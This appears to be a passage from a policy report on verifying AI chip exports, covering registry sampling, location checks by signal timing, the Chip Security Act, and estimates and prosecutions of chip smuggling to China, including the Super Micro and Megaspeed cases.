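The size of the registry hardly matters in the first three rows. If 1% of chips were missing, 300 checks would work as well for 200 million chips as for 20 million. In the last row the number is a little below 3 divided by *p* because inspectors would not check the same chip twice. The MIRI draft sets a limit of 16 H100s, and no practical sample would detect 17 missing chips. Random checks can deter large-scale diversion, but they can't enforce a limit that low.

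The sample also has to be random across the whole registry. Suppose the 20 million chips are in 1,000 data centres of equal size, and the missing 1% are the entire contents of ten of them. An inspector who checked 30 chips in each of ten randomly chosen data centres, to save on travel, would still make 300 checks but would have only about a 10% chance of finding a gap. If the missing chips had been replaced with dummies that fooled inspectors half the time, even a fully random sample would need 600 checks instead of 300 to have the same chance of finding a gap.

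A gap does not prove that anyone diverted a chip. If clerks had made honest mistakes in 0.5% of the entries, 300 checks would have a 78% chance of finding at least one. Inspectors would have to follow up each case and learn the normal error rate.

Sampling from the registry can't find chips that were never in it. To find those, inspectors must also pick chips in a data centre and check whether they are in the registry. They can do this only in buildings they know about, so the factory counts remain essential.

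### What is known without a registry

The best public substitute comes from Epoch AI. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. Of the rest, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers as a group and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. They call the units chips, but judging by Epoch AI's other figures, the units are probably H100-equivalents.

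Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains the method. Researchers estimate sales mainly from the revenue of Nvidia and other vendors. They then divide the chips among customers, using company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports of large purchases. Because many of these inputs are uncertain, they run the calculation many times with different plausible values and publish the median and a range. The largest owner is Google, with about 25% of all the AI computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*

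These are estimates of totals, so they could not show that a particular thousand chips had disappeared. They exclude unsold stock, and the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips. Vendors count a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, often a server assembler, so a chip may appear in the data months before anyone switches it on. The figures show who owns the chips, not who uses them or where they are. A chip that OpenAI rents from Microsoft counts as Microsoft's, whichever country it is in.

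Epoch AI separately estimates where chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15% in identified facilities comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which in November 2025 covered 13 large American sites with about 2.5 million of the world's 15 million H100-equivalents. Coverage reached 44% across 86 sites by September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and 46% by 3 December, according to its *Methodology*. The 90% interval is wide, from 30% to 79%.

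Epoch AI finds sites through news reports, permits and satellite images. It looks for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. It estimates the power available to the computers from the number and size of the cooling units, then uses that figure to estimate the number of chips. If a building supplies 100 megawatts to its computers, and each 1,000-watt chip needs another 740 watts for the rest of the server and network, the building can power about 57,000 chips. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time, so the real number could easily be as low as 41,000 or as high as 80,000.

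This search misses many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together may hold a lot of chips. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, yet one can house tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret data centres. Satellite images are still useful for checking what operators register. If an operator registers 20,000 chips in a building with cooling for 57,000, an inspector has a good reason to visit.

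### A register of machines

Lithography machines would be much easier to register than chips. ASML reported selling 418 in 2024, including used ones, and only 44 were EUV machines. Few manufacturers would have to report, whereas each dual-use item controlled by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate export controls, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, according to Belfield. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking critical equipment as well as chips.

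ASML already needs to know a machine's serial number, configuration and address to service it. An official register would also record the owner, every resale or move, and the removal of major parts such as the light source. Used machines need the most attention, because a broker may sell one without telling the maker, and an owner who doesn't use the maker's servicing may not report a move.

A machine's logs could also help inspectors check a chip factory. The immersion machine in the earlier example made 1.5 million exposures a year, and each wafer needed 40. If the factory reported only 30,000 wafers, those would account for 1.2 million exposures. The other 300,000 would be enough for 7,500 wafers, or 225,000 good processors at 30 per wafer. Test wafers and repeated exposures would explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. Inspectors would also want to know which patterned plates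 the machine had used, since each chip design has its own.

Registering every etching, deposition and testing machine would take more work than registering lithography machines, because there are more of them and more companies make them, including Chinese firms that might not report to a foreign registry. It makes sense to start with lithography, where a missing entry matters most and is easiest to notice.

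### Cost, secrecy and access

The database would be cheap. At 10 kilobytes per entry, records for 20 million chips would take up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a laptop. If staff spent five minutes on each chip's records over its lifetime, at $50 an hour, the labour would cost about $83 million, compared with around $500 billion for the chips at $25,000 each. Inspections, secure keys and delays to shipments would cost more, but probably not enough to decide whether chips should be tracked.

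The harder problem is that the records would reveal sensitive information. TSMC does not want competitors to learn its failure rates, and Google would not want Microsoft to see how fast it is expanding. A list of every large data centre would also be useful to thieves, spies and anyone planning an attack. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* also raises concerns about individual privacy, and suggests tracking only certain chips or large quantities. Scher and colleagues similarly ask countries to make a "reasonable effort" to monitor sales above one H100-equivalent, without registering every loose chip.

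Different users need different parts of the registry. A customs officer needs to know whether a chip's number is genuine and whether its owner has reported it missing, but not what the owner paid for it. Second-hand buyers could use the same limited search, which would make stolen chips harder to sell. A national regulator needs the full entries for its own country. Foreign governments are the difficult case because they want proof that the entries are true, but they are the users that owners trust least.

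Cryptography can let inspectors check a sample of the owner's records while the rest stay secret. The owner runs each entry, together with some random digits, through a program that produces a short code, and gives the inspectors only the codes. Nobody can work out the entry from its code, but any change to the entry would produce a different code. The inspectors pick 300 codes at random, and the owner reveals those entries and shows them the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* also mentions proposals to keep the records on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter secretly, although it would also preserve any entry that was false from the start.

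Neither method shows that the owner has entered every chip. To check that, someone has to compare the total number of entries with the number of chips the factories made, but TSMC and its customers now keep those production figures private.

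## Checking where a chip is after delivery

A registry relies on owners' reports, so an owner who has sold chips to a smuggler can keep reporting them as present. Location verification means checking that a delivered chip is where its owner says it is. Officials can visit the data centre, rely on reports from the owner or another company, or have a computer send the chip a message over the internet and time the reply.

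### Visits, reports and signals

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls its visits end-use checks. An officer at the Malaysian data centre in the earlier example could count the 125 servers, read the numbers of a random sample of chips and ask to see customer contracts. A visit can also reveal things that a signal from a chip would not, such as that the buyer's registered office is an empty room.

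The officer needs the host government's consent. Under an October 2022 policy, if a government blocks a check for 60 days, BIS starts moving the buyer to its Unverified List, which makes exports to that buyer harder. After another 60 days, the buyer risks being moved to the Entity List. A visit also shows only which chips are present that day. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, complains that the American bill on location checks mentions only "periodic" audits. An operator who knows the date can borrow chips to replace missing ones, so inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do.

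Having owners report where their chips are costs almost nothing and needs no foreign government's consent. The value of a report depends on what the owner would lose by lying. A large cloud company would risk heavy fines and the loss of future chip supplies, while a shell company set up for one purchase can disappear.

Researchers at CSET compared physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation on whether each was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that only physical inspections and timed signals met all four criteria. The other methods were not secure enough, and some were also inaccurate or hard to verify.

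GPS is one of the methods that failed, because satellite signals are too weak to work well inside a data centre and a cheap transmitter can imitate them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another idea, in which neighbouring systems regularly confirm that they can still reach each other. This would show that a group of servers had stayed together, but it would not detect a smuggler moving the whole group.

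### The timing calculation

Light travels through ordinary optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, or two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A server at a known place asks the chip for a signature, as an inspector's computer would, and measures how long the reply takes. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore proves that the chip is within 500 kilometres of the server.

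Suppose the server is in Singapore and the Malaysian company says its chips are in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 kilometres away. The fastest possible reply would take 3.1 milliseconds, but cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the real reply might take 7 milliseconds. That would show that the chip is within 700 kilometres of Singapore. Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a chip there would need nearly 20 milliseconds to reply, and one in Shenzhen would need about 26.

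| Reply time | Greatest distance from Singapore | Where the chip could be |
|---|---|---|
| 5 ms | 500 km | Singapore, much of peninsular Malaysia, nearby parts of Indonesia |
| 7 ms | 700 km | All of peninsular Malaysia and more of Indonesia |
| 15 ms | 1,500 km | Much of South-East Asia, but not Hainan or mainland China |
| 30 ms | 3,000 km | Kuala Lumpur or Shenzhen |
| No reply | No limit | Anywhere |

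The 7-millisecond reply rules out mainland China but does not prove that the chip is in Malaysia. A second server, in Kuala Lumpur, could confirm that it is. If the chip replied to that server within 1 millisecond, it would have to be within 100 kilometres of the city, where all the land is Malaysian.

A slow reply doesn't show where a chip is. A smuggled chip in Shenzhen might take 30 milliseconds to answer, but so might a chip that is still in Kuala Lumpur, where it belongs, if its traffic took an indirect route or a firewall delayed it. One fast reply is enough to show that a chip is near the server, so the server can send a hundred requests and keep the shortest time. If one rack is always slow while the racks beside it answer in 7 milliseconds, officials have a good reason to visit.

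The main strength of checking location by signal timing is that a smuggler can add delay, which makes a chip look farther away, but cannot remove the time a signal needs to travel. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the Washington think tank IAPS, concludes that timing is much harder to falsify than GPS and, though much less precise, is precise enough for export controls.

Microwave links and hollow fibres carry signals faster than ordinary fibre, at close to 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a cautious regulator would use that figure instead. The 7-millisecond reply would then mean the chip was at most 1,050 kilometres away, still far short of Hainan. The 15-millisecond reply would put the limit at 2,250 kilometres, which would no longer rule out Hainan.

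The method also works less well near a border. Hanoi is about 130 kilometres from China, so a server in the city would need a reply within 1.3 milliseconds to show that a chip was not in China. Vietnam would need servers close to its data centres, or more visits.

### Keys, firmware and servers

A smuggler who extracted a chip's private key could leave a cheap device in Kuala Lumpur to answer location checks while the chip ran in Shenzhen. A smuggler without the key would have to forward each check to the chip in Shenzhen, and the extra distance would noticeably delay the reply.

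The method also depends on firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip and handles the signature. A chip can reject firmware that its manufacturer has not signed, but this protection fails if an attacker finds a flaw in it or steals the manufacturer's signing key. Manufacturers can fix many flaws with updates, but an owner trying to evade the check will not want to install them.

Officials must know where the timing servers are and trust whoever runs them. Using several servers with different operators can reduce the risk of relying on a dishonest one. Officials also must not subtract the time the chip needs to produce a signature from the measured response time. If they subtracted 2 milliseconds and a faster device needed only 0.5, that device could appear 150 kilometres closer than it was.

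Chips in an offline data centre cannot respond to remote location checks. Some banks and armed forces keep their computers off the internet for security. Chips that are broken or in storage cannot respond either, so checking any of these chips still requires a visit.

### What already exists

CSET's researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of timed signals and physical inspections. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals in any scenario. Tavenner reports that the researchers still want some inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

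IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost under $1 million to set up and run for several years. If a site visit cost $10,000, $1 million would pay for 100 visits, while the system's servers could check every connected chip daily. But the estimate doesn't cover investigating the chips that fail. If the system included a million exported chips and one in a thousand failed each month for innocent reasons, officials would have 1,000 false alarms a month.

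Nvidia has built much of what such a system would need. In December 2025 Reuters reported that the company had developed software that estimates a chip's location from how long it takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to other internet-based location services, which can usually identify the right country. The company planned to offer it first for Blackwell chips and was looking at offering it for older ones. Nvidia also has monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. The Washington Examiner describes the location service as opt-in, which would make it little use against smugglers, because they would not opt in.

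Many chips already in use could probably support timed checks. The H100 and later Nvidia data-centre chips have built-in keys that can prove their identity, and AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains why a firmware update could be enough to add the checks. The A100 and older chips lack the same identity features, so officials would have to rely more on visits to check them.

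*Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, a campaign document from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, points to working prototypes on Nvidia chips. These small trials support the claim that the method can work, but they do not show how many false alarms a system with a million chips would produce.

US authorities have used a cruder method, secretly putting tracking devices in shipments they considered likely to go to China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). These devices track a box or a server, and a smuggler who finds one can remove it. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios confirmed in 2025 that officials were discussing both software and physical tracking, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House considering chip tracking to curb AI hardware smuggling to China*.

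### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The version in the December 2026 defence bill would require exported AI chips for data centres to have a security mechanism to verify whether they have been diverted, according to Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026).

Representative Bill Huizenga set out the details in an amendment he offered to the defence bill in June 2026, which the U.S. House of Representatives published. It covers chips and computers in export-control classes 3A090, 4A090 and the related ".z" classes, but only if the seller designed or marketed them for data centres. Gaming cards are therefore exempt, as are ordinary central processors and network switch chips.

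The Commerce Department would study the options and report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 days and require the checks within a year. The requirement would apply when someone exported, re-exported or transferred a chip. If the Malaysian company received its H200s before the requirement took effect, the chips would be exempt until the company sold or moved them.

The amendment lists several permitted mechanisms:

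- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site;
- periodic confirmation by an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable;
- timed signals to a trusted server;
- any other method that Commerce finds can show with "significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a destination of concern.

An American company that chose to confirm its own stock would have to certify that it kept continuous control of the chips, including their repair and disposal. The Malaysian company could choose this option only if Commerce judged it reliable. Commerce could also require different mechanisms in different regions, such as timed signals in Malaysia and annual reports in Germany.

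The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), a marked-up draft from July of that year, shows how the bill changed.

| | July 2025 draft | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for checks | One year, up from 180 days in the original bill | One year |
| What a check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether anyone has illegally diverted it to a destination of concern |
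| Reporting | Licence holders must report credible evidence of diversion or tampering | Commerce may require a report when a check fails to clear a chip |
| Stronger mechanisms later | Commerce must require those it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them |
| Notice to Congress before a waiver | 7 days | 30 days |

The timing method suits the 2026 wording better than the 2025 wording, which required a check to establish a chip's location. That is difficult from one distant server. Under the 2026 wording, a 7-millisecond reply to a server in Singapore would normally be enough, because it rules out China. A check with this weaker aim would miss a chip that moved from Malaysia to Thailand without permission, unless Commerce had named Thailand a destination of concern.

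The change could make reporting requirements stricter or looser. Under the 2025 draft, a company that never looked for its chips would have had no credible evidence to report. The 2026 amendment would let Commerce require a report whenever a check was inconclusive, so the lack of a clear result could start an investigation. But Commerce would not have to include this duty in its rule, and it could waive the whole requirement if it found, among other things, that the checks placed an undue burden on American competitiveness.

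### Would checks lead to more sales?

Supporters say location checks would let officials approve more exports. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that BIS now has to choose between broad restrictions, which drive customers to Chinese suppliers, and generous approvals, which let smugglers obtain more chips. If officials could see that chips stayed in Malaysia, they could approve more sales there. The July 2025 draft similarly predicted "streamlined and larger shipments" for partner countries. Some technology companies supported the bill in a letter and disputed the claim that it would hurt American exports, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*.

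This argument is stronger now that exporters need a licence for Malaysia. An exporter could offer timed checks as a reason to approve an order. However, the Act would not oblige BIS to approve anything. Under the Act, Commerce would only recommend possible changes to export controls for chips that have the mechanisms. Buyers would have to accept the checks before knowing whether they would gain easier access.

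Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip's location means little without information about who is using it. A processor in Singapore could serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. This is correct, and timed signals do not address rented computing power. They still make one kind of evasion harder, because a company that has shipped its chips to Shenzhen cannot easily make them appear to be in Singapore.

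### The dispute over back doors

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says that Nvidia's staff reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports his account, relaying an interview in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine, and Foster said the company never put this in writing. Nvidia's own location software is better evidence than Foster's account that the basic method is feasible.

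The objection about trust is harder to answer. Nvidia's public position is "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." The company argues that hackers could exploit a hidden control and that foreign customers would stop trusting American chips. Opponents compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read users' messages.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that a location check does not decrypt anything or expose the customer's data or model. The check shows only which chip answered, when, and how far away it could be. The group adds that companies would hold the location data and tell the authorities only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

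That second reply overstates the protection. Both the 2025 draft and the 2026 amendment would let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and user, and require companies to supply the information. The government could build a detailed register even without a live feed.

The amendment's protection against kill switches is also limited. Under its wording, nothing in the section directs Commerce to require a kill switch or changes to hardware, but Commerce's other powers stay the same. Congress could reassure foreign buyers more by banning remote shutdown.

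Even a ban would not satisfy a buyer who distrusted Nvidia. A manufacturer that can add a location check through a firmware update could also add other functions, and most customers cannot inspect all of the firmware. Nvidia said in December 2025 that it planned to publish the source code of the part its customers install, but that would let them inspect only that part. Anyone who buys an advanced chip has to trust its designer to some extent, with or without the Act.

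Chinese regulators have used this uncertainty. When they questioned Nvidia about the H20 in July 2025, they cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips. Nvidia's denial concerned the chips it was selling then, but the regulators could point to a bill that would change future ones. The amendment would also apply to lawful exports to China, where a timed signal would achieve little. If BIS had licensed a chip for a company in Shenzhen, a fast reply from Shenzhen could not show whether the Chinese army was using it.

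Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) warns that the American authorities could trace the location and operating status of chips even in European and Asian research institutions. It also argues that official visits challenge the host country's sovereignty and could turn a data centre into an American "enclave".

Timed signals would be less intrusive than visits because no foreign official would have to enter the building. They would still reveal when a chip was switched on and, over time, how many chips an owner was running. A host government could limit what the US government learns by operating the timing servers itself and reporting only whether each chip passed or failed. The US government would then have to trust those servers, or run a few of its own in neighbouring countries to check the results.

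## How many controlled chips are diverted and how cases come to light

The case for location checks depends partly on how many chips would be diverted without them. Nobody knows the number, because successful smugglers leave few records. Researchers have estimated it using evidence from sellers in China, court cases, customs figures and the gap between the number of chips made and the number installed.

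### Counting sellers and cases

For *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a Center for a New American Security paper, Grunewald and Fist (2025) first searched three online marketplaces in the Chinese market and found 132 listings for controlled chips. Sellers who stated their stock averaged about 1,200 chips per server listing and 400 per card listing, which implied a total of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable.

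Grunewald and Fist estimated smuggling in 2024 by multiplying the number of sellers by each seller's yearly sales. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which reuses the method, lists plausible values of 38 to 150 sellers and 204 to 12,000 chips per seller. Multiplying the lowest values gives about 7,800 chips a year, and multiplying the highest gives 1.8 million. Both inputs are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest at once, so the CNAS range is narrower, from 20,000 to 800,000 chips, with a central estimate of 140,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later used this figure to project smuggling in 2025.

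Epoch AI added a second method, which starts from a list of every public allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI reduced that total to account for allegations that might be false or overstated, then scaled it up to account for unnoticed smuggling. It assumed that 10% to 80% of smuggling comes to light, with a median of 25%, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gives about 530,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 700,000 from counting sellers. Combining the two gives a median of 660,000.

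The result of the second method depends most on the detection rate. The true total is 1.25 times the confirmed one if prosecutors and journalists find 80% of smuggled chips, and ten times if they find 10%. The available evidence is not enough to tell which rate is closer to the truth.

### Counting imports and electricity

Customs records can point to smuggling even when no one has noticed a crime. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An importer has little reason to hide the goods from Chinese customs, because China does not generally ban the sale of chips that the United States controls.

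*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an article by the research firm SemiAnalysis, found a larger gap between Chinese and Taiwanese trade records. The value of servers that China reports receiving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending. Taiwan records where it ships a server, while China records where the server was made, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia can count as trade from Taiwan to China only in the Chinese figures. The customs category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal to sell. But servers from Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000, a price far more typical of AI servers. The article estimates the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026.

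SemiAnalysis also compares the chips that leave the factories with those installed in known data centres outside China. The firm concludes from the shortfall and its private sources that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. Outsiders can check the trade statistics but not most of this calculation.

If the chips were all B200s, 1.5 gigawatts would run about 860,000 of them, equal to 2.0 million H100s. This uses the earlier figure of 1,740 watts per chip, of which the chip itself draws 1,000. If they were all H100s, which draw 700 watts each, the same ratio of total power to chip power gives about 1.2 million. Both chip counts are too high if the firm's figure includes cooling. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* gives up to 1.5 million chips, which appears to allow 1,000 watts per chip and nothing for the rest of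 the server.

The table gives the estimates in one unit, with 90% intervals in brackets. The conversion for the customs gap assumes that the whole gap consists of AI servers and uses Epoch AI's figures for the Super Micro case, in which $2.5 billion of servers equals about 141,000 H100s.

| Estimate | Period | Published figure | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
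| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 chips | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 466,000 chips | 660,000 (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Juniewicz, Malaysia only | 2024–25 | $3.2 billion gap | About 180,000 |
| Nanos and colleagues | To late 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts | About 1.2–2.0 million |

### Why the estimates differ

Much of the spread between the estimates comes from the different periods they cover. The CNAS figure covers one year, while the SemiAnalysis figure includes most of 2026, when chips were more powerful and trade was larger. ChinaTalk and Epoch AI give fairly similar chip counts. They differ more in H100-equivalents because Epoch AI assumes that Blackwell chips made up about half of the chips smuggled in 2025, whereas ChinaTalk assumes more H100s. Tavenner cites an estimate of over 450,000 smuggled chips, but this appears to be ChinaTalk's figure for H100-equivalents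 rather than a count of chips.

Two cases, Super Micro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (111,000), make up 89% of Epoch AI's total of allegations. Epoch AI treated them as separate in April 2026 because Megaspeed seemed to have other suppliers. Prosecutors connected them in December, so the list may count some servers twice. Nvidia also says it has since found substantially all of Megaspeed's chips. Without Megaspeed, the total would be about 171,000 H100-equivalents.

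The Center for Technology and Statecraft, a research initiative, published a wider study in December 2026 that distinguishes six routes by which China gets AI computing power. Its estimate of how many Blackwell chips one company, ByteDance, legally rents from American cloud providers ranges from 10,000 to 200,000, according to *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips* (Rogelberg, 2026). If even legal rentals are that hard to measure, a twentyfold range for smuggling is not surprising.

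It seems safe to conclude that smugglers had moved hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate would be about 3% of the world's AI computing power but a third of China's. A US official could therefore be correct in saying that nearly all chips go where they should, even if a Chinese developer gets much of its computing power from smuggled chips.

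### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the Californian server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They also charged a sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, and a contractor, Ting-Wei Sun. The servers, which contained Nvidia chips, were worth about $2.5 billion and went first to a company in South-East Asia, which Bloomberg identified as OBON in Bangkok, according to *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026).

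The March indictment specifies about $510 million worth of servers that arrived in China in April and May 2025. Prosecutors do not claim to have traced every server, but they allege that most of the rest also went to China, arguing that the South-East Asian company could not have stored or used what it bought. Grunewald similarly argues that the servers would have needed over 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, when all of Thailand had only a few hundred.

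Official inspections did not stop the shipments. The defendants allegedly showed inspectors replica servers after the real ones had gone to China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Counting the servers would not have revealed that any were missing. Super Micro's compliance checks also failed, because one of the people accused of evading them was a senior executive and board member.

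On 8 December 2026 prosecutors added a fourth defendant, Shuwei Shao, who owns a Chinese electronics company. They allege that Shao financed servers for the Singapore cloud firm Megaspeed and its customers, hid who had ordered them and coordinated their shipment to China. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Shao conspired with Liaw, Chang and others. One of Shao's companies allegedly develops parts for Chinese missile and radar systems.

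Sun, who pleaded guilty in October, is the only defendant convicted so far. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, while Chang and Shao are fugitives, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals" and says it has refused to do business with Megaspeed since February 2025.

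### Megaspeed

Megaspeed bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. That was generally legal at the time if neither Megaspeed nor its ultimate parent was headquartered in China. US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed also sent servers to China.

American officials noticed that Megaspeed had imported more chips than its disclosed data centres could hold, according to Tom's Hardware. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June. BIS agents inspected a site in Singapore with local police that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) gives this official timeline.

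Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of them. Two of the eight data centre operators on Nvidia's list of sites said they had no Megaspeed servers. Nvidia later visited more warehouses and said it had identified "substantially" all the chips, but it has not said how many were in those warehouses.

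Two people told The Information that Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive, helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips to China, worth at least $7.5 billion. Grunewald cautions that it is unclear how many of these were Megaspeed's. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025 is 466,000 chips. If the claim is true and most of the shipments took place by then, either one network accounts for about half of that total or the median is too low.

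Megaspeed categorically denies smuggling and says its business is lawful. Prosecutors have not charged it, although they allege in the December indictment that it facilitated diversion. Singapore's government has also opened an investigation. Nvidia could not at first find 50,000 chips during an audit, but nobody has publicly established that they went to China.

### A rack in Shanghai

In November 2026, journalists reported that an Nvidia GB300 rack, a Blackwell system with 72 chips, was at a Shanghai site linked to Megaspeed. The Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte replied that it had shipped the rack to Malaysia in late 2025 as a licensed sample, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). How the rack got from Malaysia to China is unconfirmed.

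Seventy-two chips is a small number compared with the other cases, but this case is useful because the sale seems to have been legal. If Gigabyte's account is right, its records correctly showed a delivery to Malaysia, but officials could not have learned from them what happened next. A journalist found the rack before any official said publicly that it was missing.

### How cases come to light

Most of these cases started when two sets of records disagreed, as with Megaspeed's imports and its data centre capacity. Hardly any began with a shipment being stopped at a border. Grunewald notes that reporters found another possible case through Chinese financing documents, which indicate that the AI developer Moonshot AI is renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. The servers' owner, a drone distributor, reportedly got them from an arm of an online alcohol retailer. Moonshot disputes the documents.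 The research organisation C4ADS (2026) has mapped other chips that reached China through university purchases and South-East Asian shipping routes.

These records exist because smuggled chips are handled by ordinary businesses after they arrive. Lenders want to know what they have financed, and resellers have to advertise to find customers. But this evidence usually appears months after the sale, so investigators can use it to prosecute people and estimate totals, but seldom to recover the chips.

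Employees and suppliers may learn of a diversion before inspectors do. In the Super Micro case, drivers, warehouse staff and brokers may all have seen something that an inspector did not. CNAS recommends paying whistleblowers whose reports lead to penalties. Rewards would also bring in some false or malicious reports, and BIS would need staff to screen them.

### Huang's testimony and Nvidia's position

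Nvidia used to call smuggling allegations "tall tales" and say there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion, according to the Washington think tank FDD (2026).

Jensen Huang changed part of this position before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) that he now believes people are smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. But he testified that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. Senators also questioned him about a personal relationship with Alice Huang, who is not related to him. US officials accuse her of links to Chinese intelligence, and China denies the accusation.

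Huang testified that Nvidia had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or the company, according to Newsweek's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Five days after the hearing, prosecutors published the indictment that ties Megaspeed to the Super Micro servers. Nvidia says it is cooperating with the government. The Straits Times reported that the company has delayed its quarterly report while it examines possible export-control violations.

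Nvidia could have complied with the law even if hundreds of thousands of its chips reached China. Until November 2026 an exporter generally needed no licence to sell to a Malaysian or Thai company without a Chinese parent. The sale would be illegal if the exporter knew that the buyer intended to divert the goods, or was aware of a high probability that it did. Super Micro says it stopped dealing with Megaspeed in February 2025, and Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list four months later. Investigators will want to know what Super Micro had learned by February and whether Nvidia could have learned it too, though this timing does not show that Nvidia knew of any diversion.

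### What BIS has to work with

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in the 2025 fiscal year, and Congress raised it to about $235 million for 2026. The budget pays for licensing, rule-writing and enforcement for goods of all kinds, from AI chips to machine tools. The servers in the Super Micro case were worth more than ten times the 2026 budget. CNAS estimates that the profits from three smuggling cases reported in 2024 exceeded what BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

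BIS has only about a dozen export control officers abroad. In 2023, one officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia. The officers and other American officials complete roughly 1,000 to 1,500 end-use checks a year, for goods of all kinds.

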